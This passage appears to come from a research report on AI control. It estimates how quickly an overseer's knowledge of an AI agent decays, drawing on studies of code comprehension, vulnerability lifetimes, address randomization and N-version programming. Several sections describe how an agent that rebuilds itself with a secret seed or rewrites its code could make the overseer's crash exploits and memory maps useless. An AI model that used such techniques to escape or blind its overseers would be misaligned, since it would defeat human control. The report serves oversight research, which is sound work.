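| Somebody else | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

All of this took place in one session, so participants had little time to forget. On a survival curve, the knowledge starts from a lower point. An overseer whose agent writes its own code is closest to the bottom row.

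The gap was larger when an agent edited the files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game with either such an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students who used the agent built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. The two groups then did about equally well at extending their games without the agent. Balepur and colleagues think the agent's users had better code to start from but understood it less.

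Professional engineers showed a similar loss when they learned a new programming library with AI help. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who didn't (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026).

Some experiments found no loss. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar program. Copilot made them faster and more successful, and their comprehension scores did not change significantly. But they all worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the program better when they used it, which could have hidden a loss. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), quiz scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI help and 3.23 without. Most scores were close to the maximum, so the quiz may have been too easy to show a difference.

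AI can also improve understanding of code if the tool is built for that purpose. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports an experiment with a tool that attaches short explanations to the code it generates. Programmers who used it answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot. An overseer's understanding of AI-written code therefore probably depends a good deal on how the tool presents it.

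### Why line turnover is a poor measure of lost understanding

The share of unchanged lines in a codebase can be much higher or much lower than the share of knowledge about it that still holds.

Suppose the software around the agent has 10,000 lines in three parts: a planner that proposes commands, a checker that compares each one with a list of permitted commands, and a runner that carries out those that pass. Over two years, the developers rewrite all three parts in a faster programming language. None of the original lines is left, so by this measure the team knows nothing. But commands still reach the runner only through the checker, so the team still knows where to intercept them.

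The structure of real programs seems to change slowly. *Empirical Confirmation (and Refutation) of Presumptions on Software* (2012) compared 76 pairs of successive versions. In the median pair, the new version kept 97% of the old version's types, the main units of these programs, and 94% of the links between them. Some pairs changed far more, including one in which only 23% of the links remained. Even if every release kept 94% of the links from the one before, only 54% of the original links would remain after ten releases.

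Now suppose that nobody rewrites anything, but a developer changes one word in the runner. The original line is

if approved and sandboxed: run(command)

A command runs only if the checker has approved it and it will stay inside the sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what it can reach. The developer changes "and" to "or". Now an unapproved command can run inside the sandbox, and an approved one can run outside it. The team may have concluded that the agent could never alter its own logs, because the logs are outside the sandbox. That conclusion is no longer safe, even though 99.99% of the lines of code are unchanged.

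Rereading the code might not reveal the change. The errors that Oertel and colleagues inserted included altered conditions of this kind, and participants missed about a third of the errors in unfamiliar code, even though they were reading a single short program and knew it contained errors. A team that tried to run an unapproved command in the sandbox after every update would find the change immediately.

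## How long knowledge of a software flaw stays usable

The team knows which file name causes the crash, and also the vulnerability behind it, a missing length check. As long as nobody else knows about the missing check, the team can keep exploiting it unless the developers happen to fix it while rewriting that code. If somebody else finds it, the developers will probably patch it, and anyone who reads the patch can see where the flaw was. After that, the knowledge is usable only on copies of the software that haven't been updated.

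### Flaws that are still secret

Ablon's RAND study of 207 exploits is a useful baseline because a private group had found the underlying flaws and kept them secret, as an overseer might. The data end in 2016, long before AI models could search for flaws.

Ablon's survival analysis used 127 exploits for which she knew when the group had found the flaw. Each flaw was either still secret or had been made public by other people. A quarter of the flaws were public within 1.51 years of being found, and half within 5.07 years. Another quarter were still secret after 9.53 years. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8.

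Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the measured curve never reached zero and was not enough to calculate a mean. Ablon estimated the mean of 6.9 years by fitting a constant-hazard curve to the data. The table compares that curve with the measurements.

| Time since the group found the flaw | Public by then, measured | Public by then, constant hazard with a mean of 6.9 years |
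|---|---|---|
| 1.51 years | 25% | 20% |
| 5.07 years | 50% | 52% |
| 9.53 years | 75% | 75% |

The match is close, partly because the 6.9 years came from the same data. The early gap of five percentage points amounts to six or seven exploits, which could easily be chance. If the gap is real, some flaws were easier to find than others and became public early. Either way, a secret flaw that has lasted five years seems about as likely to become public next year as one the group found last month.

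Ablon compared types of flaw, operating systems, open and closed source code, and ways of reaching the target, and found no statistically significant differences in how long exploits lasted. Each category had so few exploits that she could have missed real differences. Still, an overseer who knows of several weaknesses has no good way to tell from their type which will last.

After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a fully working exploit for it. An overseer who loses an exploit but still knows of the flaw might therefore have no working method for about three weeks. An agent on Composer's five-hour cycle would be updated more than 100 times in that period.

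### How secret flaws end

The 6.9-year figure measures how long a flaw stays secret, which is different from how long it stays usable. The outcomes of all 207 exploits show this difference.

| What had become of the flaw | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that somebody maintains | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that nobody maintains any more | 13 |
| Outsiders found it, and a security notice or patch followed | 69 |
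| Outsiders mentioned it in public, with no security notice | 6 |
| The group itself made it public | 8 |
| Developers removed it while revising the code, without recognising it | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Developers had removed 21 of the flaws by accident, so the exploits for them worked only on older versions. Ablon left these 21 out of the survival analysis because nobody else had discovered the flaws. The 6.9-year figure therefore overstates how long exploits work on the latest version.

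The average exploit in the analysis had been under observation for about three and a half years. If the 21 had lasted about that long before the developers removed them, counting their removals as endings would lower the mean to roughly 6 years.

The true figure could be much lower. Researchers who build exploits told Ablon that code changes ended most of their exploits, and that other people discovered the flaws less often. If code changes end more exploits than discovery does, the combined rate of loss is more than twice the rate from discovery alone, and the mean usable life is less than 3.5 years.

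The group's records don't support this. Outsiders had found 75 of its flaws, while code revision had removed 21, or at most 45 if it had also removed all 24 of the uncertain ones. But the people Ablon interviewed included members of other groups, who may have worked on software that changed faster. Ablon had no data on what caused each flaw to become known, so the question remains open.

The distinction matters to an overseer because discovery depends mostly on how hard people look for flaws, while churn depends mostly on how much code the developers change. A flaw disappears once all the code that contains it has been removed or replaced. About half of the lines in a typical open-source project are gone after 2.37 years, but if an agent gets new code several times a day, churn could remove its flaws within weeks, even if nobody is looking for them.

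At the other extreme, no vendor will ever patch the 13 flaws in abandoned software, so knowledge of them can stay usable. Similarly, if an overseer keeps an old, frozen version of an agent as a fallback, knowledge of that version will stay accurate as long as nobody changes it.

Many flaws can also become unusable at once, because a general protection can block many exploits without repairing the flaws they use. The flaws that the group found in 2010 fared worse than those from any other year, and Ablon suggests that general protections vendors introduced from 2011 may explain this.

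Nine of the exploits relied on flaws that the group had bought from outsiders, and none survived. Code revision removed two, and the other seven became public after an average of just under a year and a half. Nine is a small sample, but bought flaws may be more likely to become public because the seller also knows about them.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Ablon also asked how much of a stock of secret flaws other people would find in a given time. Outsiders found and published 5.76% of the stock in the median year and 0.87% in the median 90-day period. Over the full 14 years, 40% of the flaws became public, including eight that the group published itself. Without those eight, outsiders found 36%.

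The median yearly figure, 5.76%, is less than half what the survival analysis implies. If the hazard is constant and flaws stay secret for 6.9 years on average, about 13% become public each year. The median is lower partly because the yearly percentages had a standard deviation of 6.79 points, and a median gives little weight to a few very bad years. The stock also included exploits that the survival analysis left out, such as those that code revisions had made unusable. For an overseer planning several years ahead, 13% is the safer figure.

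At that rate, a team that knows of one secret flaw has about a 13% chance of losing it within a year. If it knows of three, and losing one doesn't make losing the others more likely, the chance of losing all three in that time is about one in 400. But researchers told Ablon that when somebody publishes a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the code, so the team would be safer if its three flaws were in different components.

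Rediscovery looks much more common among people who report flaws to software makers. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often a second, independent party reported the same serious flaw.

| Software | Flaws | Share that a second party also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 14.0% |
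| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the paper had higher rediscovery rates. Herr and colleagues lowered them after finding that many of Chrome's supposed duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. The figure for OpenSSL is probably too low. Two parties found Heartbleed, its most famous flaw, within days of each other after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them.

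The 12.7% covers the time each flaw stayed open to a second report, which was usually short, so it is not a yearly rate. More than 60% of the repeat finds in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. For Chrome, this means about 6.5% of flaws had a second finder within a month, whereas the private group typically lost less than 1% of its stock in three months.

The difference probably comes from who was looking and how. People who hunt for rewards search the same popular products with similar tools, and they tend to find and report the easiest flaws first. The private group may have been looking for different flaws by different methods. An overseer who finds a weakness in an afternoon with a standard tool should therefore expect others to find it soon, while a weakness that took an expert a month of reading to find is more likely to stay secret.

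Neither study measured how often two parties find the same flaw when both keep their findings secret. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, makes this point about intelligence agencies. Critics of the agencies' secret stockpiles worry that a rival agency might find the same flaw and keep quiet, but Ablon could count only flaws that became public. Clary thinks Ablon's figure could overstate the risk, since rival agencies may search in different places, and he notes that it leaves out theft. For an overseer, theft is the more obvious danger, because an agent that can read the team's files does not need to find the flaws itself.

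### How long flaws stay in the code

A third way to measure the life of a flaw is to count from the date a programmer introduced it. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) did this for more than 5,000 publicly listed flaws in 11 open-source projects. For most of them, the researchers had to estimate that date from the history of the surrounding lines. A single estimate could easily be wrong by two or three years, but the errors largely cancelled out in averages.

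The mean lifetime of the flaws was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the best-fitting constant-hazard curve had a half-life of 1,041 days. The curve fitted well for lifetimes up to about 5,000 days, which covered 98% of the flaws. The mean varied widely between projects, from 758 days in Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based, to 3,169 days in the network tool Tcpdump.

If the chance of a fix stays constant over time, a flaw that has been in the code for three years will remain there for about four more on average, just like a new one. But Alexopoulos and colleagues could include only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed. Ablon's analysis included flaws that were still secret, which may be why her mean is longer.

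*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,464 flaws in six concurrently maintained versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its first fix in a given version was 5.4 years overall, 3.0 years in the newest version and 7.3 in the oldest. A flaw that affected several versions counted once for each, so long-lived flaws have extra weight.

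Przymus and colleagues conclude that newer versions get their fixes sooner. But some of the gap must arise because old versions take in little new code, so the flaws now found in them are mostly old. A flaw's severity rating had almost no bearing on how long it lasted. The median lifetime was 2,115 days for flaws rated critical and 1,562 days for those rated low.

These lifetimes are far longer than the 34-day median that Przymus and colleagues found in their earlier study of 9,800 projects, because that study measured time only from the first public sign of each flaw.

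| What the clock measures | Typical time |
|---|---|
| From a private group's discovery to public knowledge | Median 5.07 years |
| From introduction to fix, 11 open-source projects | Half-life 2.9 years |
| From introduction to fix, Linux kernel versions | Median 5.4 years |
| From first public sign to last recorded fix | Median 34 days |

So a flaw usually goes unnoticed in the code for years and is then publicly known for a few weeks before the developers repair it. In the study of 9,800 projects, the median time a flaw was public before repair was between 24 and 28 days for projects with fewer than 1,000 contributors, and 68 days for larger ones. Projects with frequent changes took 25 days, and less active ones took 64. An overseer of a frequently changed agent with a small development team should expect a publicly known weakness to be repaired quickly.

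Flaws are also getting older. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of a flaw at its repair rose by about 43 days each year. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, examined 31,267 reports on open-source packages and found that average lifespans rose by 85% between 2017 and 2024 (the paper's introduction gives 95%). They see this as a possible sign of declining security.

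Flaws seem to be getting older mainly because the code around them is getting older too. Alexopoulos and colleagues found little support for a more hopeful explanation, that developers are introducing fewer flaws than before and the ones left to find are therefore mostly old. If new flaws were becoming rarer, the shape of the curve should have changed over the years, but it stayed exponential while the mean grew.

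### After the patch

A flaw that was hard to find among millions of lines is easy to locate once developers have patched it, because anyone can compare the two versions and see what changed. In the Linux kernel, three quarters of the fixes added nine lines or fewer, and the vast majority touched a single file. The changes that introduced the flaws were much larger.

The speed at which exploits appear has long favoured attackers. The study of 9,800 projects by Przymus and colleagues cites older research by Frei and colleagues on 14,000 vulnerabilities published between 1996 and 2006. In 95% of cases where an exploit existed, it was available within a month of the flaw's publication.

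Attackers now often exploit a flaw before the software maker releases a patch. *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's security company Mandiant, gives a mean time to exploit of −7 days, measured from the patch's release, so on average attackers were already using the flaw a week before the patch came out.

A negative mean does not show that attackers usually strike before the patch. Suppose attackers begin using nine flaws three days after their patches come out, and a tenth flaw 97 days before its patch. The mean is

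(9 × 3 − 97)/10 = −7 days

even though nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. Mandiant's figure also covers only flaws that attackers used and that somebody caught them using, which are a small minority of all flaws. It does show that some attackers knew of flaws well before the public did, and that waiting for the patch is no protection against them.

Organisations then have to install the patch. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, and found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. The median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching, since a median for all of them would require at least half to have been fixed. The typical delay across all the flaws is therefore longer.

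A company that leaves even one machine unpatched has not "fully" patched the flaw. An attacker who can use any machine in the company can still exploit that one, but an attacker who needs a particular machine may find that its owner patched it on the first day. An overseer who needs to halt every one of a hundred running copies of an agent can no longer rely on the old file name once the first copy gets the update.

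Some copies of a program never get the fix. Ablon mentions that nearly a million computers still carried the Conficker worm six years after it was discovered and patched against. In 2012, the security company Rapid7 examined an older version of some networking software, which the software's developers had rewritten in 2010, and found that many devices still ran the vulnerable code. Knowledge of an old version can therefore stay useful for years after it stops applying to the current one, as long as somebody records which version runs where.

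### Patches that miss, and flaws that come back

A patch may fix one flaw but leave related flaws in place. In 2015, researchers disclosed a set of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files. According to Herr and colleagues, the patch for the original flaw did not fix many of the related ones, and other people later found several of these independently. An overseer told that the developers have "fixed Stagefright" would still need to know which flaws they had fixed.

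*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that developers mostly remove flaws by adding stricter checks on inputs. Such a check can cover one path into a component and miss another. In the team's case, the developers might add a length check for uploaded files but forget about files the agent creates. The old file name would then fail in the obvious test, an upload, but still work when the agent creates the file.

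The same code can also exist in more than one product. Ablon describes a flaw in code shared by a Microsoft product and another company's product. Somebody found the flaw in the Microsoft version, and Microsoft patched it. The other product stayed unpatched, and nobody outside the group seemed to know about the flaw there.

A flaw can disappear and return. Alexopoulos and colleagues traced one that a programmer added to the Linux kernel in 2015. A code cleanup removed it about a year later, but nobody noted that it had been a security problem. Six months after that, a change that added new features brought it back, and the developers fixed it again within a month. An overseer who crossed this flaw off the list after the cleanup would have been right for only six months.

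Some flaws become usable only after the system changes. The private group in Ablon's study had found one that it could not exploit in the 32-bit version of a system. The flaw became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out, and it lasted more than five years before it was patched. Many exploit developers keep lists of flaws that they can't use yet and try them again after each release, because this takes less work than finding new ones. An overseer could do the same with weaknesses that have stopped working.

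Ablon also found official public entries that understated what a flaw allowed. One described a flaw as a way to crash a program, but the group knew it could also give an intruder greater privileges. A team that relies on such entries could dismiss a flaw that threatens containment.

### What AI is doing to these lifetimes

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, says the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser by itself. If models can do that routinely, flaws that used to stay secret for years might stay secret for only months.

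Others doubted that the change was so large. A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists had reacted more calmly than governments. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that much still depended on how well people directed the models and checked their findings. It also noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits in outside tests, so the ability was not confined to one company.

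The most careful comparison, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, to about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of new flaws had surged, but so had spending on the search, including an Anthropic programme worth more than $100 million, and the extra money would have turned up more flaws even with an older model.

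Faster exploit writing shortens the step that took Ablon's group a median of 22 days. It makes a saved exploit less valuable, because anyone who knows of the flaw can soon build another, and it gives defenders less time between a patch and the first attacks. However, how long a flaw stays secret depends on how fast people and models find it.

The direct way to test how much less time flaws now stay secret is to take a set that somebody has kept secret and measure what share a model finds in a fixed time. A count of new discoveries isn't enough, because the answer also depends on which kinds of flaw are being found. Suppose models find ten times as many flaws a year as people used to. If they are equally good at finding every kind, the hazard, or the rate at which a given secret flaw is found, is ten times higher, and the mean time a flaw stays secret falls from 6.9 years to about eight months.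 If the extra finds are nearly all easy ones, the hard ones may stay secret almost as long as before.

Past experience with automatic tools is a reason for caution. Fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs and watch for crashes, have found many flaws over the past decade. Yet Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant fall in the lifetimes of the memory-related flaws that fuzzers are best at finding. Average lifetimes are also slow to show a new tool's effect. When a tool starts to uncover flaws that have been in the code for ten years, the average age of repaired flaws rises at first, even though every secret flaw is now more likely to be found.

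But models are improving much faster than fuzzers did. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. If each secret flaw's monthly chance of being discovered started at the level in Ablon's data and doubled every 4.7 months, half of the flaws would be public after about 15 months, compared with 4.8 years if the chance stayed constant. This is only an illustration, because the institute measures the length of the tasks models can complete, and the rate of discovery may not rise at the same pace.

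More people are also gaining access to AI models that can find software flaws. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their warning to mean that they no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities out of the wrong hands. Each additional person with such a model makes it more likely that someone will find a given flaw.

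After a flaw is found, somebody still has to confirm that it is real, write a patch and install it, and the delays in Verizon's figures came from that work. If models find flaws faster than people can repair them, more flaws will be known but unpatched at any one time. An attacker could keep using such a flaw, but an overseer could no longer count on being the only one who knew about it.

The team that knows which file name causes a crash may no longer be able to use that flaw if the agent's developers run a model over the code to make it safer. The team could estimate this risk by running a similar model over each new version, without any hints. If the model reports the missing length check within an hour, the team should assume that the developers, and perhaps the agent, can find it too.

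## Software changed on purpose to make knowledge useless

Developers who can't find every flaw in a program can still make the flaws harder to exploit by changing the details that an exploit relies on. Software diversity means making copies or versions of a program that do the same job but differ, so that knowledge of one does not apply to another. Unlike ordinary updates, which make knowledge out of date by accident, diversity is intended to do so. It therefore gives some idea of how briefly a technical detail can stay true when someone is deliberately changing it.

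Cohen (1993), in *Operating system protection through program evolution*, proposed creating equivalent programs automatically. He put much of the blame for successful attacks on "the static nature of defense, and the dynamic nature of attack". Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, suggested random changes that respect a program's specified behaviour. They varied the amount of memory that a program reserves when it calls a function. This disrupted a simple buffer overflow attack, in which an input too long for its reserved space spills into the memory next to it.

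### Moving code around

Most computers now block data from running as code, so an intruder can't just feed new instructions to a program as input. Some intruders instead make the program run short fragments of its own code, called gadgets, in an order its programmers never intended. To use a gadget, an intruder has to know its address in memory. Developers can change these addresses without changing what the program does.

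| Method | What it moves | When |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse layout randomization | Large pieces, such as a whole library, with the inside of each piece unchanged | Each time the program starts |
| Fine-grained randomization | Functions, smaller blocks or single instructions | When somebody builds, installs or starts the program |
| Re-randomization | Functions or smaller blocks, over and over | While the program runs |

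Mainstream operating systems use the coarse method, in which one leaked address reveals the others in the same library. For example, an intruder who has studied another copy may know that a fragment lies 300 bytes after the start of a library. If the intruder learns that the library now starts at address 5,000, they can calculate that the fragment is at 5,300. Fine-grained randomization prevents this by also rearranging the inside of the library.

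According to *Security through Diversity* (2014), companies typically adopt protections that barely slow programs down and work with nearly all existing code. Fine-grained methods have trouble with both. In *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (2019), Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues measured average slowdowns of 3% to 23% for four fine-grained tools, whose makers had reported 0.3% to 5%. None of the four could fully randomize the standard library that most Linux programs depend on. The researchers could obtain a working version of only one of six tools that re-shuffle a running program.

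### Counting the fragments that survive

Researchers measure how much of an intruder's knowledge could carry over from one version of a program to another by checking what share of the code fragments in the first version lie at exactly the same address in the second. *Constraint-Based Software Diversification for Efficient Mitigation of Code-Reuse Attacks* (Tsoupidi, Castañeda Lozano and Baudry, 2020) calls this share the gadget survival rate.

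A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, produced up to 200 versions of each of 17 functions from widely used test programs. It could reorder instructions and make other changes, as long as the slowdown predicted by its own model of running time stayed within a set limit. Moving a single instruction by one place can spoil a fragment. The table shows the share of version pairs in which no fragment survived.

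| Slowdown allowed | Lowest function | Median function | Highest function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 47% | 94% |
| 5% | 57% | 70% | 99% |
| 10% | 63% | 76% | 99% |
| 20% | 70% | 87% | 99% |

Allowing a 5% slowdown produced most of the improvement. With no slowdown, some functions were hard to vary because many of their instructions depended on one another and had to stay in order. In the worst case, 31% of pairs still shared more than 40% of their fragments. One function had no alternative versions until the slowdown limit reached 10%, so the first two rows cover only 16 functions.

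These functions had between 10 and 30 instructions each, and Tsoupidi and colleagues expect larger programs to allow more variation. They compiled the functions for a processor design common in small embedded devices, and they counted fragments but did not try an attack.

In *Algorithmic Diversity for Software Security*, Stewart (2018) counted survivors in a full-sized program, the database SQLite. He made sets of 25 versions by inserting instructions that do nothing, which moves the code after them to new addresses. Each set contains 300 pairs of versions.

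| How the do-nothing instructions went in | Surviving fragments, all pairs | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|
| At random, before 5% of instructions | 3,706 | 12.4 |
| At random, before 50% | 621 | 2.1 |
| Before every instruction | 1,580 | 5.3 |
| By a plan that kept the versions apart, plus some at random | 311 | 1.0 |

Padding every instruction made the versions more alike again because it left fewer choices to chance. The planned method worked best because it used the earlier versions to choose each new one, whereas random choices sometimes repeat.

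If 10% of fragments survive, each independently of the others, an exploit that needs five has a 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, chance of still working. Survival often isn't independent, though. For example, everything before the first inserted instruction stays where it was, so an exploit that uses only that part of the program would still work.

### How often a running program has to change

Differences between copies of a program do not protect against an attacker who can read the copy under attack. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) uses John Knight's term "temporal diversity" for software that changes from one moment to the next. This kind of diversity matters most to an overseer, who usually watches one particular system.

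Ahmed and colleagues measured how fast such a program has to change. They assumed that the attacker already had one address in the running program and could read its memory. From that address, the attacker reads the surrounding code, follows its references to other code, and gradually rebuilds the map. The researchers timed how long it took to find a useful set of fragments this way in 17 programs, including web servers and browsers.

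The fastest time was between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, depending on which of several sets of fragments the attacker needed, and the average was between 3.5 and 5.3 seconds. A program that changed its layout more often than every 1.5 seconds would therefore have done so before the attacker finished in all of these tests. The starting address did not affect what the attacker eventually found, though some starting addresses were quicker.

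The limit of 1.5 seconds depends on the computer and on how efficiently the attacker searches. Analysing the code took about 85% of the time, and reading it took the other 15%. If the analysis took no time, the limit would fall to roughly 0.2 seconds. The tests also left out other defences, such as memory holding code that can be run but not read, which would slow the attacker or stop the search.

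Changing the layout this often slows programs only a little. With the one re-shuffling tool that worked, programs ran 3% slower when the layout changed every second, 5% slower at ten changes a second, and 12% slower at a hundred. Ten changes a second would be fast enough to defeat even the attacker whose analysis is instant.

If software shuffles its addresses once a second, an address that somebody learns at a random moment stays correct for half a second on average. Shuffling does not repair the software's flaws, and the median secret flaw in Ablon's data stayed secret for about five years.

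In the team's case, the length check is missing under every layout. An intruder who wanted to take control of the agent with an overlong file name would need correct addresses, and wrong ones would probably crash the program. The team only wants a crash, so randomization can stop the intruder's exploit without stopping the team's. However, extra padding of the kind Forrest and colleagues tried might absorb a name that is only slightly too long.

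### Faults that survive a complete rewrite

Writing the program again from scratch would change far more than its layout. Engineers have tried this since the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently, so that two rarely fail on the same input.

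The best-known test of the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently appeared in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Most were very reliable, and six never failed.

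Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests, judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults the researchers first examined all appeared in programs from both universities.

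More than one student made the same geometry mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot one of the two cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. Whenever the second program failed, so did the first. Somebody who knew the inputs that broke the second program could have used them to break the first without seeing it.

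Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They also suggest that testing may catch unique faults more easily, which would leave mostly the common ones. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

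The result has held up with AI programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs then failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent.

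Many of the programs contained the same mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they often calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages didn't do much to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

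Majority voting between three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of that 387 came from one very bad program, which the other two in a group could outvote. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake, and about a third of the groups still failed, some on as many as 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a broader test, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected programs by 12 language models for 224 problems, leaving out problems that were too easy or too hard to be informative. In 65.9% of pairs, the two programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when the same model had written all five. Asking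 the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

Stronger models had more distinctive failures, so mixing good models from different makers should help. But different programs by the same model still tended to fail together, and even different patterns of failure often had the same cause.

These experiments counted wrong answers, which are not always security flaws, and all the programmers worked from the same specification. Still, an agent that replaces one of its own modules will probably use the same model and much the same instructions as before. The team should try its old weaknesses on the new module before crossing them off, even if no line of the old code remains. (Whether successive models share weaknesses of their own is a separate question.)

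### Who holds the seed

Computers usually make random choices with a generator that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who has the seed, the original program and the shuffling tool can rerun the tool and work out every address. Diversity therefore makes knowledge of addresses out of date only for people who don't have the seed.

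This fits Kerckhoffs's advice, because the shuffling method can be public as long as the seed stays secret, and a leaked seed is easy to replace.

A seed also has to be long enough. A program with 20 functions has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible orders. If the seed is only 32 bits, the tool can produce at most 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion. Someone with the tool could try every seed and keep those that match the addresses they already saw.

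An attacker who can read memory doesn't need the seed, because the running program contains the layout that the seed produced. Ahmed and colleagues' simulated attacker got the layout this way. Reading memory is the only way to get the layout if the tool takes its random numbers from hardware and keeps no record of them.

Some forms of diversity don't depend on a secret. *N-Variant Systems* describes running two or more variants of a program side by side on the same input and comparing their behavior. If two variants keep their memory in ranges that don't overlap, an attack that relies on a particular address can work in at most one of them, and the other's failure reveals the attack. For the kinds of attack that the designers planned for, this works even if the attacker knows everything about both variants. An overseer could therefore use this arrangement even if the agent might read the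 team's notes, provided that the agent can't alter the comparison.

Suppose the agent rebuilds its own software, chooses the seed and keeps it where the overseer can't read it. The overseer, like the attacker in Ahmed and colleagues' paper, would then have to map the program before the layout changes again. The agent could make every map out of date within a second, with a slowdown of about 3%. Any emergency tool that relied on finding a certain piece of code at a certain address would almost never work.

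But an overseer may be able to pause the program, which an intruder usually can't do. The layout can't change while the program is paused, so the team can take as long as it likes to map it. The team can use the map to find out what the agent was doing or to change something before the agent resumes. Once it resumes, the map's addresses soon become wrong again.

Shuffling addresses would leave much of what the team knows still true. For example, if commands must pass through the part that checks them to reach the part that runs them, they must do so wherever the two parts lie in memory. Shuffling therefore does little to help an agent escape an overseer who understands the design, though it works well against one who has only a list of addresses.

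An agent that rewrites its source code can change the design too, and there may be no seed for recomputing the result. If a language model wrote the new code, reproducing it could require the same weights, the same settings and the model's entire input up to that point. Even a cooperative agent might therefore have no short secret to share. The overseer would then have to read the new code, which takes much longer than running a shuffling tool again.

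When changes do come from a seed, the developers can have the overseer issue a new one for each rebuild. The overseer can then run the same tool on its own copy of the source code and compare the result with the program the agent is running. If nothing else in the build varies, the two should match exactly. If they don't, the agent has used a different seed or changed something besides the layout.

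## Whether attacks on one model still work on the next

The crashing file name exploits ordinary code, but the language model inside the agent has its own weaknesses. Suppose the team has found an odd message that makes the agent abandon its current task. The message could be useful in an emergency if it still works after the next update. Outsiders who collect messages that make agents misbehave have the same problem, and researchers have studied their messages much more closely.

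An adversarial input is designed to make a model give a wrong or forbidden answer. It can look almost normal. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a line about actors in which "jovial" replaces "happy". The meaning hardly changes, but a model may misjudge whether the writer liked the actors. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids.

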